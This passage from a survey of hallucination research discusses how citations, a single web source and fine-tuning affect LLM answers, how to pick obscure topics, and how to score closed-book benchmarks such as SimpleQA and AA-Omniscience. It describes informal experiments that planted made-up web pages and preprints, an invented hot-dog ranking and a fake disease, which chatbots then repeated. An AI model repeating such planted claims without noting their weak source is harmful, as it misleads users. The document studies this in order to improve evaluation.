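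Khurana and colleagues' figures show two exceptions to their statement that every model did worst on true claims with made-up citations. Gemma 3 4B made errors on 24% of those claims but on 42% of false claims without a citation, and for DeepSeek V3.2 the figures were 16% and 19%. Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models. However, the original general-knowledge claims had no citations, so the "real" ones added to them came from papers on other subjects.

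The form of the citation mattered more than the journal's prestige. Opening with "According to" and a source was the worst or second-worst format in five models, while giving only an author and year was the safest in six. A made-up article in a leading journal had about the same effect as one in an obscure journal.

*Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies* (Mao, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) describes FalseCite, a forerunner of this test that used only false claims. Randomly chosen citations raised the error rate in all three models tested, from 24% to 64% for GPT-4o-mini, from 35% to 53% for Mistral-7B and from 62% to 78% for Falcon-7B. Citations that matched the subject of the claim raised the error rate less.

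This conflicts with the later result for GPT 5.4 mini, which made fewer errors on false claims with made-up citations. The two results come from different models and judges. Mao and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade answers without giving it the correct labels, and GPT-4.1 was right only 75.2% of the time on a separate hallucination test. In one of their examples, it accepted a false statement about the Golden State Warriors, a basketball team, because the citation looked plausible. The earlier increase is therefore less reliable than the later result.

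Both studies measured whether answers were right or wrong, but not how strongly they were worded. A test of overstatement would give a model the same hedged finding with and without a citation and ask it to explain what researchers know. For the island study, one prompt might begin "According to the *Journal of Apiculture*" and the other might give only the finding. If the model wrote "prevents" more often after the first prompt, the citation would have led it to state the claim more strongly.

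### When one page supplies the whole answer

On an obscure topic, a web search may find only one page. If a model's answer repeats that page's claim but omits that it was the only source found, readers may assume the claim has wider support. In two informal tests, people published made-up claims online and then asked AI systems about them.

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, posted an article on his personal website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited an invented contest in South Dakota. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. He had also invented traffic officers famous for hula-hooping. His interviewer searched for them during the conversation, and Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its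 search results, repeated details about two of them. This second result is better documented because someone other than Germain saw the answer.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to fool an AI tool by publishing an article that named her the winner of a later contest in Paris, but the tool still named Germain as champion. He suspects that his claim had an advantage because several other pages now mentioned it, including his BBC article explaining that it was false. If he is right, a correction can make a false claim more prominent in search results. One failed attempt can't confirm this, but it shows that publishing a page isn't always enough to fool the tool.

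Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania, a disease that supposedly affects the skin around the eyes. She describes the project in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. She wrote research papers under the name of a made-up scientist at a made-up university and posted them as preprints, which appear online without peer review. She also mentioned the disease in blogs, so chatbots had several pages to draw on.

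When she described red or pink eyelids, the chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested the invented disease, bixonimania, only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen. A peer-reviewed paper by other researchers later cited it as an emerging condition, and she believes this made the chatbots treat it as more credible. That paper gave the claim a respectable source without adding any evidence, much as papers in Greenberg's network did.

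Osmanovic Thunström discusses both training data and live web access, but her account doesn't establish which one the answers came from. Web access seems more likely to explain Germain's results, because the answers changed within a day and training a new model takes much longer.

The hot dog answers would pass a simple groundedness check, because Germain's page did name him as champion. But they omitted that the page was his own, which any reader would want to know before believing the ranking. The bixonimania preprints included their own warning. The methods section stated that the whole paper was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. A chatbot that drew on them and offered the disease as a possible diagnosis had left out this warning, the most important qualification in its source.

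These accounts show that AI systems can repeat false claims that have very little support. They don't establish whether systems also strengthen a true but tentative finding when only one page reports it. An evaluator could test this by publishing hedged pages about harmless invented subjects, with one page for some and ten for others. If models dropped the hedges more often for the subjects with one page, the small number of sources would itself be a cause. In a related failure, an agent cites a page it never opened.

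### Further training on scientific papers

Some developers take a general-purpose model and train it further on scientific papers. Abu Ahmad and colleagues compared seven such models with the general-purpose models they were built from. They concluded that the scientific models wrote with more certainty but were less confident internally, as measured by the probability a model gave to each token it produced.

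The scientific and general models differed only slightly in certainty of wording and internal confidence. On the six-point scale for certainty of wording, the median was 4.87 for scientific models and 4.84 for general ones. Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations, was 0.15, and researchers usually call 0.2 small. The median internal confidence corresponds to an average probability of about 86% per token for the scientific models and 88% for the general ones, with a d of 0.36. With thousands of answers in each group, even small differences are statistically significant.

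Not every pair follows the overall pattern. The table shows how the mean scores changed after fine-tuning. Internal confidence is the average logarithm of the token probabilities, so a negative change means the scientific model was less confident.

| General model | Scientific model | Certainty of wording | Internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B | SciTulu 7B | +0.056 | −0.062 |
| Tulu 2 70B | SciTulu 70B | +0.009 | +0.036 |
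| Llama 3.1 8B | OpenScholar 8B | +0.006 | −0.014 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SciLitLLM 7B | −0.035 | −0.057 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | SciLitLLM 14B | −0.016 | +0.009 |
| Qwen3 8B | S1-Base 8B | +0.062 | −0.044 |
| Qwen3 32B | S1-Base 32B | +0.020 | +0.041 |

Only three of the seven scientific models both sounded more certain and had lower internal confidence than the models they came from. Internal confidence fell in all four pairs with 7 or 8 billion parameters and rose in all three larger pairs, so the overall fall may not apply to large models. Both SciLitLLM models sounded slightly less certain than the models they came from.

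Abu Ahmad and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning teaches models the assertive style of scientific papers without improving their knowledge. But scientific papers also contain hedges. GPT-OSS detected them in nearly all the articles in most of the journals Thelwall studied, so fine-tuning on such papers could just as easily teach a model to be careful. The outcome may depend on which papers or sections the developers used and how they turned them into training examples. Abu Ahmad and colleagues didn't control for these differences.

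Its measurements also don't show whether the models overstated anything. The paragraphs had no source to compare them with, and most of the concepts came from review papers with more than 100 citations, so a confident description may often have been justified. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has fully validated certainty of wording as a measure of overclaiming, and their human study didn't check it. The automatic estimator also gives nearly all text a high score.

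A better experiment would fine-tune two copies of a model on the same papers, one with the hedges intact and one with them removed. Both copies would then summarise new findings on obscure subjects, and judges would compare each summary with its paper. Any difference in how strongly the two copies state claims would come from the wording of the training text.

### Which causes have experimental support

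Citations have the strongest experimental support as an influence on models' answers, because researchers added and removed them while keeping the claims the same. But those experiments measured errors rather than overstatement, and some models became more suspicious of cited claims, so we don't yet know whether citations cause overstatement. The hot dog and bixonimania tests were also interventions, but they were informal and had no comparison group. They showed that a few pages can be enough to produce a false answer.

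Comparisons of models at different stages of training link preference training (RLHF) to confident phrases in answers. That it also makes models restate a source's claims more strongly is still a hypothesis. The evidence that scientific fine-tuning contributes is weaker, because its effect on wording was tiny and changed direction between models.

Exaggeration in press releases and citation chains is well documented, and a model trained on such text could plausibly learn to reproduce it. This remains a hypothesis, because the studies that documented the exaggeration did not test what a model learns from those texts.

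## Choosing obscure topics and reference sources

An evaluation starts with a list of topics and, for each one, a reference document to check the answers against. If the topics are well known, or the questions are hard for reasons other than obscurity, a high error rate is poor evidence that obscurity causes errors.

### Proxies for obscurity

Ideally, an evaluator would count the training documents that cover each topic. But developers rarely publish their training text, so most evaluators use a proxy, a number that is easier to get and should roughly correlate with that count.

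| Proxy | What it counts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Page views | Visits to the subject's Wikipedia article | Free from a public tool |
| Wikidata statements | Facts about the subject in the Wikidata database | A free query |
| Citations | Later papers that cite a given paper | Free in several scholarly databases |
| Absence from Wikipedia | Whether the subject has an article | A search for each name and its variants |
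| Training-text counts | Mentions in text that a developer has released | Low if a public index exists, otherwise very high |

Page views separate famous subjects from obscure ones fairly well but rank the obscure ones poorly. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in the training text of OLMo, a family of open models. The average rank correlation between mentions and page views was 0.76, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Among the rarest subjects it was only 0.10, and close to zero for people and places.

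The sampling explains part of this contrast. Mozafari and colleagues kept the 200 rarest and 200 most common subjects of each type and left out the middle, which raises the overall correlation. Correlations also tend to be weaker within a narrow range of page views. Page views are therefore safest for separating two groups that are far apart. The researchers stopped counting views at the end of 2024, when OLMo's training text ends, because a subject such as Greenland can attract far more attention later.

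Page views also measure obscurity better for some models than for others. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compares page views with the probability that each of 22 models gave to each subject's name. The correlation averaged 0.70 but ranged from 0.51 to 0.85 across models.

Wikidata is a weaker guide. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.29 between how often subjects appear in Wikidata and in Dolma, an open collection of training text. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026), the broadcaster ESPN had at least 15 links from other facts in a database, but a name search found it only once in 200,000 Wikipedia articles. Results also vary by model. When *Beyond Questions* (2026) grouped subjects by their number of Wikidata statements, the share of DeepSeek V3.2's claims that were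 correct rose from 37% in the least-documented group to 48% in the best-documented one, while Llama 4 Scout's stayed between 43% and 46%. An evaluator who tested only Llama might conclude that obscurity made no difference.

Citation counts measure attention to a paper, which can differ greatly from attention to its subject. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) treated a paper about people who donated blood plasma after having COVID-19 as niche because it had six citations. Many other papers cover treatment with this kind of plasma, so a model could guess much of the paper's content. A paper may also have few citations only because it is new.

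A model may still have learned about a subject that has no Wikipedia article. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) asked GPT-5.1 for facts about one person, then about everything named in those facts, and so on until they had 1.6 million entries. In a random sample of 1,000, 36.8% were missing from Wikidata, but human checkers confirmed that 90.5% of those were real. GPT-5.1 had produced all these names, so the result doesn't show how many of the subjects missing from Wikidata a model has learned about. Searching by name alone can also find the wrong subject, since the entries included 309 different faculties called "Faculty of Law".

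Counts from training text are the most direct measure, but they strictly apply only to models trained on that text. Mozafari and colleagues needed 16 large computers, seven days and about 100 terabytes of storage to index OLMo's 7.4 trillion training tokens and count mentions. Counting by matching names can also produce errors. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) give the example of the Buffalo Bills, a football team also called "Buffalo", "the Bills" or "the team". A search for the full name misses many mentions, while a search for "Buffalo" also returns pages about the city. When they searched by name and its variants, as few as 27% of the retrieved passages were about the right subject.

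Gottesman and colleagues fixed this by having other models label every mention in Wikipedia with the subject it referred to, which took five days on eight high-end processors. OLMo's training text has about 2,000 times as many tokens as Wikipedia, so labeling all of it this way would take a great deal of computing. Their results also support counting how often the subject and answer appear together. Their models answered 7.4% of PopQA questions correctly overall, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appeared in the same passage.

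An easy compromise is to use two proxies that fail in different ways and keep only the topics that are obscure by both. The island beehive report would qualify if the treatment had no Wikipedia article and its name appeared only a few times in a public index of training text. Evaluators should publish both values for each topic so that others can apply different cutoffs.

### Hard questions about famous subjects

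A question can be hard for reasons unrelated to how many texts cover its subject. Few people could recite the DOI (a permanent identifier) of even a very famous paper, but anyone with the beehive report could easily find how many hives the researchers followed.

Models also make many mistakes about popular subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorts answers from Llama-3-8B by their subjects' page views. In the most-viewed group, 52% of answers were correct, compared with 5% in the least-viewed group. But 14% of answers in the most-viewed group were errors based on real associations with the subject, such as naming the city where a person worked instead of their birthplace. These errors made up 1% of answers in the least-viewed group.

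Some popularity scores mix obscurity with difficulty. *KGHaluBench* (2026) combines page views, links and page length, then weights each type of subject by the average score on questions about that type. Such a score can't show whether obscurity lowers accuracy, because accuracy is already part of it. The popularity of the answers needs checking as well as that of the subjects. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* reports that the correct option in multiple-choice tests is often less famous than the wrong ones, so a model that tends to pick famous names will lose marks even on questions about well-known subjects.

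Evaluators can check a question by giving the model the source and asking again. If the model still answers wrongly, the question is probably hard or badly worded, and the evaluator should rewrite or drop it. Kandpal and colleagues used similar reasoning when they gave human annotators the background text.

### Matched sets

In a matched design, the evaluator asks the same question about well-known and obscure subjects. For example, the evaluator might fill the template "In what year was the paper '[title]' published?" with papers that have more than 1,000 citations, then with papers that have 5 to 30. The wording and the type of answer stay the same, so familiarity is a more likely explanation for any difference in accuracy.

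The evaluator should also match the well-known and obscure sets on date, language and number of plausible answers per question. A model has a fair chance of guessing a recent paper's year but almost none of guessing its authors. If the well-known set contained more questions about years, a model that knew neither set of papers would still score higher on it.

A test of overstatement needs matched sources too. The beehive report could be paired with a small study of a famous drug that also lacked random assignment and whose researchers wrote "appeared to". If the obscure sources were mostly small, tentative studies and the well-known ones were large trials, a model might overstate the obscure findings more often because tentative findings leave more room for overstatement, rather than because the topics are obscure.

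### Niche and invented subjects

In February 2026, Fan, Delsad and colleagues ran a side experiment to HalluHard, their test of longer conversations. It had 350 short questions in seven sets of 50. Four of the sets used matched templates to compare niche subjects with invented ones, with one niche set and one fabricated set each for art and research, or 200 questions in all. The niche items were works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The other three sets covered extremely obscure or fabricated facts in history, geography and science.

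Models abstained more often on the fabricated items and made more errors on the niche ones. Scoring can't explain this, because every answer about a fabricated item is wrong, while some answers about a niche item will be right. Fan, Delsad and colleagues suggest that a niche item leaves enough traces in the training text to prompt a guess, while an invented title usually leaves none. They didn't test this explanation. With thinking turned on, GPT-5.2 abstained more and DeepSeek's model abstained less.

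The experiment had no well-known items, so it can't show how much obscurity itself increased errors. The matching may also have been looser than the researchers intended. Their example questions about art ask for the dimensions of one work and the gallery that represents another, but neither is in their list of templates.

Jung and Gonen were more favourable to invented names in June 2026, concluding from PhantomBench that invented concepts can stand in for rare ones. They asked eight models about invented names and about real terms and names, which they called rare if Dolma contained at most 15 exact matches and common if it contained at least 500. Across 64 combinations of model, dataset and question type, abstention rates for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with those for rare concepts and 0.322 with those for common ones.

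This is consistent with the HalluHard result, because a correlation can be high even when the abstention rates are very different. Suppose three models abstain on 90%, 80% and 70% of questions about invented names, and on 60%, 50% and 40% of questions about rare ones. The correlation is perfect, but every model answers 30 percentage points more of the questions about rare names. The 64 combinations also came from only eight models, so they aren't independent. The comparison covered only abstention, not whether the answers about rare concepts were correct.

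Invented names let an evaluator test a model without a reference answer. They can show that a model will describe something that doesn't exist, and perhaps which models are more likely to do so. Even these findings depend on the name being unused, and Jung and Gonen acknowledge that a concept may exist without appearing in the Dolma corpus.

A test made only of invented names rewards a model for refusing every question and can't show how accurately it describes real obscure subjects. It also can't measure overstatement, because there is no source to compare the answers with. Even abstentions can contain errors. Jung and Gonen read 64 of them and found that 17% included false or invented details about related subjects. Invented names are therefore most useful as a third set, alongside obscure and well-known subjects, with the same templates for all three.

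### When sources are few or disagree

When an obscure topic has only one source, the reference answer should state what that source reports, including its hedges, population and date. For the beehive study, this would be "treated hives on one island appeared to lose fewer bees in one winter". The evaluator should record the truth of the finding as unknown. Websites that copy the report don't count as further sources. The evaluator should also save a dated copy of the source and write the reference answer before reading any model's answer, since a fluent answer might influence the wording.

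When sources disagree, a single reference answer can hide the disagreement. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (August 2026), Pan, Lu and colleagues present ElephantBench, a set of 1,094 questions with at least two accepted answers each. They used one language model to find contradictory pairs among web pages that a quality filter had rejected, and another to write questions about the contradictions. A model with web search then looked for independent support for each answer, and human reviewers checked the results. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 13% of the 8,254 candidate questions remained.

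The researchers tested 32 models without documents or search and asked them to give every value they recalled. Kimi K3 did best, giving all the accepted answers to 52.4% of questions and only some of them to 45.3%. On average, models gave complete answers to 39% of questions when sources measured something in different ways, compared with 18% when sources simply contradicted each other. Complete answers were also more common when more documents supported the less common account. This is only an association, because the researchers counted documents in a public collection, not in each model's training text.

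An answer that leaves out one account isn't always wrong. One ElephantBench question asks how many members of New Zealand's parliament voted for a marriage bill at its first reading. The accepted answers are 78 and 80, because officials corrected the tally. A model that gives only the corrected figure gets partial credit, although its answer is accurate. ElephantBench therefore measures how many published accounts a model recalls rather than accuracy.

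It also doesn't isolate obscurity, because a page that fails a quality filter can still discuss a famous subject. One question is about Mother Teresa's date of birth. Another is about the death toll of the 1918 flu pandemic, and 30 of the 32 models gave both accepted estimates.

When sources disagree, an evaluator should find out why before setting a reference answer. Some sources give Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August, the date of her baptism. The evaluator can fix this by asking specifically about her birth. If one source corrects another, the corrected value should be the reference. If researchers used different methods, the reference should give each result with its method.

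Where sources still disagree, the reference should record the disagreement, and the evaluator should mark an answer as overstated if it presents one account as certain. If two reviewers can't agree on what the sources report, the topic is unsuitable.

### How many topics to test

ElephantBench has 1,094 questions based on 402 underlying disagreements, partly because some questions appear in two forms, one that names the subject and one that describes it. A model that never learned the second account in a disagreement will probably miss it in both forms. Claims from one answer are related in the same way, so counting each as independent makes a result look more precise than it is.

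Suppose an evaluator expects errors in 30% of claims about well-known topics and 45% of claims about obscure ones. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, called 80% power, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, the number of independent claims needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

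1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. Here the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4575 / 0.0225, or about 160 claims per group.

Suppose the evaluator checks five claims on each topic, and claims on the same topic have a correlation of 0.3. The evaluator must then multiply the required number of claims by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims per topic and ρ is the correlation. The multiplier here is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so each group needs about 350 claims. Dividing by five and rounding up gives 71 topics per group, or 142 in total.

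| Claims per topic | Topics per group | Claims per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 160 |
| 5 | 71 | 355 |
| 10 | 60 | 600 |
| 20 | 54 | 1,080 |

Checking more claims per topic soon stops helping much. Going from five claims to 20 triples the total number of claims to check but reduces the requirement by only 17 topics per group. With the correlation unchanged, no number of claims per topic would reduce it below 48. The requirement depends heavily on the correlation between claims on the same topic, which a small pilot can estimate. With five claims per topic, a correlation of 0.1 would require 45 topics per group, while 0.5 would require 96.

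By the same formula, HalluHard's side experiment, with 100 niche and 100 fabricated questions, could reliably detect only gaps of about 19 percentage points or more for any one model, such as 30% against 49%, even if every question were independent. Matched pairs may require fewer topics than the formula gives, because comparing similar topics removes some of the variation. The reduction depends on how closely results agree within each pair, which a pilot can also estimate.

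## Testing recall without sources

A closed-book test measures what a model can recall and whether it declines when it can't. The evaluator turns off web search, supplies no documents and asks short questions with one checkable answer, such as the name of a town's first librarian. The evaluator marks each reply as right, wrong or an abstention. The report should give all three counts, because a wrong name misleads the user, while "I don't know" only fails to help.

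The prompt should tell the model that it may abstain. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) asked models for the answer without an explanation and told them that admitting ignorance was better than answering wrongly. Without such an instruction, a model might reasonably treat the test as an exam and attempt every question.

Some replies fall between the three outcomes, so the evaluator needs to set rules for them in advance. In one of Jackson and colleagues' examples, a model is asked who first proposed a well-known thought experiment in philosophy. It replies that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is the right answer, but their rules count the reply as an abstention. A rule that grades any name the model offers might mark the same reply right or wrong. Jackson and colleagues also have a fourth grade, partially correct, for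 accurate answers at the wrong level of detail.

Graders can agree with each other and still break the grading rules. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), Sadi, Tasin and colleagues had two people grade answers to factual questions. The written rules counted a request for clarification as an abstention, but both graders marked many such requests as wrong. Their agreement was still high, with a kappa of 0.85, because they made the same mistake. The researchers later changed 247 of the 1,420 labels. Reading a sample of the replies in each category would have exposed the problem sooner.

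### SimpleQA

Jason Wei and colleagues introduced SimpleQA, a widely used closed-book test, in 2024. It contains 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president of Mexico. Wei and colleagues suggested a score that subtracts points for wrong answers. According to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), others have often used plain accuracy as the headline result, contrary to the original intention.

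Ranking models by accuracy rather than error rate can change which one looks better. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every SimpleQA question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so it ranks below o4-mini on accuracy.

SimpleQA tests recall only if the model can't search the web. With search, the model can answer most of the questions by finding the right page, so a score near 100% would show little about what it remembers.

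### How AA-Omniscience was made

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, released the AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025. At launch it had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose these fields for their economic importance and their need for precise facts.

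An agent built on GPT-5 did most of the work. It took facts from authoritative, up-to-date publications and turned them into questions with short, exact answers. It then revised or removed questions that were ambiguous or depended on the wording of one document. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020, and it dropped a question about the date the Python 3.13 documentation was last edited.

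Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the test difficult. A high error rate on AA-Omniscience therefore partly reflects how they selected the questions, and doesn't predict how often a model errs in ordinary use. The test has no measure of popularity, so it can't separate obscurity from difficulty.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that, because one model wrote the questions, the wording may suit GPT-5 and its relatives better than other models. They also note that all the questions are in English and many sources come from English-speaking countries.

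### Accuracy, hallucination rate and net score

AA-Omniscience reports three figures from the same set of grades. If c is the number of correct answers, p the number partially correct, i the number incorrect and a the number of abstentions, then:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The net score, which the 2025 paper calls the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. A right answer adds one point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and a partial answer or an abstention counts as zero.

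The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly, not among all questions or all the answers it gave. Multiplying this rate by the percentage of questions that the model did not answer correctly gives the number of wrong answers per 100 questions.

The table does this for four models from the launch. Accuracy and hallucination rates come from Jackson and colleagues, except Claude 4.1 Opus's hallucination rate, which comes from the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The last two columns are calculated from those rounded figures.

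| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong per 100 questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39 | 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49 | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22 | −6 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, published as 4.8, because it gave fewer wrong answers. Only Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 scored above zero, so a model that abstained from every question would have scored zero and come fourth out of 36. Even the model that abstained most often attempted 42% of the questions.

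The best model also depended on the subject. Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Among models with published sizes, larger ones tended to be more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

The hallucination rate, meaning wrong answers as a share of all questions the model doesn't answer correctly, can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 10 wrong and abstains on 30, for a rate of 25% (10 of 40). Its developers then teach it the answers to 20 of the questions it abstained on. It now gets 80 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 10, so its rate rises to 50% (10 of 20). The number of wrong answers per 100 questions is a safer measure for comparing models.

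### What changed in version 1.1

Version 1.1 of the Artificial Analysis benchmark, released in October 2026, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis says it removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published with the first version, added new questions, and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones. GPT-5.6 Luna replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge model. Most models score lower on the new set because the easy questions are gone, so a drop between versions doesn't mean that a model got worse.

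Developers can test their models on a new public sample of the questions. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. The scores may diverge as the public questions enter training data.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results page ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. These scores depend on which 3,000 questions were in the test. This gives Fable's score a margin of error of about three points either way, so its two-point gap with Opus could be due to chance.

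Fable has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Since the net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, Fable must give about 68 − 46 = 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. That leaves 10 that it skipped or got partly right, for a hallucination rate of about 69%. Claude 4.5 Haiku also gave 22 wrong answers per 100 on the older questions, but its hallucination rate was only 26%. This shows that hallucination rates can differ widely even when the number of errors is the same, though it doesn't compare the models' ability, because the two sets of questions differ.

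Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54. If its accuracy is A%, then A − 0.11 × (100 − A) = 54, so its accuracy is about 59% and it gives about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. Carbon answers fewer questions correctly than Fable but abstains far more often when it would have been wrong.

Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. It isn't among the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. A model can therefore have a low hallucination rate whether its knowledge is good or modest.

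Artificial Analysis also includes this test in its overall Intelligence Index, where accuracy counts for 10% and the hallucination rate for 5%. The hallucination rate rises as a model abstains less, so if Fable learned the answer to one more question in every 100 and stopped abstaining on it, it would gain about 0.1 points for accuracy and lose about 0.1 for the higher rate. A score that directly subtracts wrong answers avoids this problem.

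### Setting the cost of a wrong answer

The one-point penalty per error is a choice, and a different penalty can change the ranking. The table shows scores for Fable and Carbon, per 100 questions, under three penalties.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |

Fable leads if there is no penalty for errors, and Carbon leads if the penalty is one point or more. They tie at roughly half a point, which is the lower penalty that Jackson and colleagues suggest for a future version. Someone who can check every answer quickly might prefer Fable, but users usually can't do this on an obscure topic and would then be better off with Carbon.

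The cost should follow from how sure a model ought to be before it answers. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs L points, and abstaining earns zero. A model that has probability q of being right can expect to score:

q − L(1 − q)

This is positive only if q is greater than L / (1 + L). A model that wants the highest score should therefore answer when its chance of being right is above that threshold, which we can call t, and abstain below it. Rearranging t = L / (1 + L) gives the cost that produces any chosen threshold:

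L = t / (1 − t)

| Threshold (t) | Cost of a wrong answer (L) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |

The penalty for a wrong answer rises steeply because errors are rare near the top of the confidence scale. A confidence of 90% implies nine right answers for every wrong one, so the wrong answer must lose nine points to cancel out the points from the right ones.

In the earlier example, two models each know 800 of 1,000 answers. One abstains on the rest, and the other guesses, getting 50 right and 150 wrong. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, the model that guesses scores 850 − 150 = 700, while the one that abstains scores 800. They tie if the penalty is a third of a point, which corresponds to a threshold of 25%, the chance that a guess is right.

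Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. The prompt might say that a wrong answer loses three points, or that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer. Both rules set the same confidence threshold for answering. The model can then guess when the penalty for errors is small and abstain when it is large. Kalai and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini once the prompts stated the scoring rule, presumably because it guessed more when guessing carried no penalty.

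Rescoring old answers, as in the comparison of Fable and Carbon, can't show how a model would adjust to a stated penalty for wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues told models to avoid wrong answers but didn't state a penalty. If they had stated a penalty of three points, Fable might have abstained more and scored well above 2. An evaluator who cares about a particular threshold should state it in the prompt and run the test again. Running the test at several thresholds also shows whether a model can adjust how often it abstains.

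### Checking confidence given as a number

A model can also report how sure it is, which lets the user choose the threshold afterward. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, asks for a confidence score with every answer. To check calibration, the evaluator groups answers by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share that are right. A common summary is the expected calibration error:

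ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here N is the total number of answers, n_b is the number in group b, and the other two terms are that group's accuracy and average confidence.

In an invented example, a model gives 90% confidence to 60 answers, of which 42 are right, and 60% confidence to 40 answers, of which 24 are right. The first group's accuracy is 70%, 20 points below its stated confidence, while the second group is exactly calibrated. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 12 points. This overconfidence would hurt a user who wants at least 75% confidence and so keeps only the first group. With one point per correct answer and the matching penalty of three points per error, those 60 answers score 42 − 54 = −12, which is worse than the zero for having no answers.

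A model can be well calibrated without helping the user tell which answers to trust. For example, if it gives 100 answers with 66% confidence each and 66 are right, its calibration error is zero. Evaluators therefore also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for none.

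Models may overstate these numbers too. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) describes research in which models that rated their own step-by-step explanations gave an average confidence of 94%, however good the explanation was. That research dates from 2023, so it may not describe current models.

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested the related skill of putting a known probability into words. They gave nine models 100 simulated predictions of an event, such as a flood or an allergic reaction to a drug. The models chose one phrase for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another for how uncertain the prediction was. They usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same data again, but their phrases did not reliably follow the order of the numbers. They were worse at describing uncertainty than likelihood.

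The test itself may be partly responsible for the models' poor results on uncertainty. All the simulated predictions were fairly precise, so a sensible person might call most of them "highly certain", but the scoring penalises a model that uses only a few of the phrases. The models also did poorly when the prompt gave them summary statistics, so difficulty in analysing the data doesn't fully explain the result. Seven of the nine models were small or medium-sized open ones, so the findings may not extend to the strongest systems.

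### Whether hedges track confidence

Most users never ask a model to give its confidence as a percentage. They see phrases such as "probably" or "I think", which help only if the model uses them consistently. If a model always wrote "perhaps" when it was 80% sure, the word choice would be odd but still informative. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions to see whether they used such phrases consistently, even if not in the usual sense.

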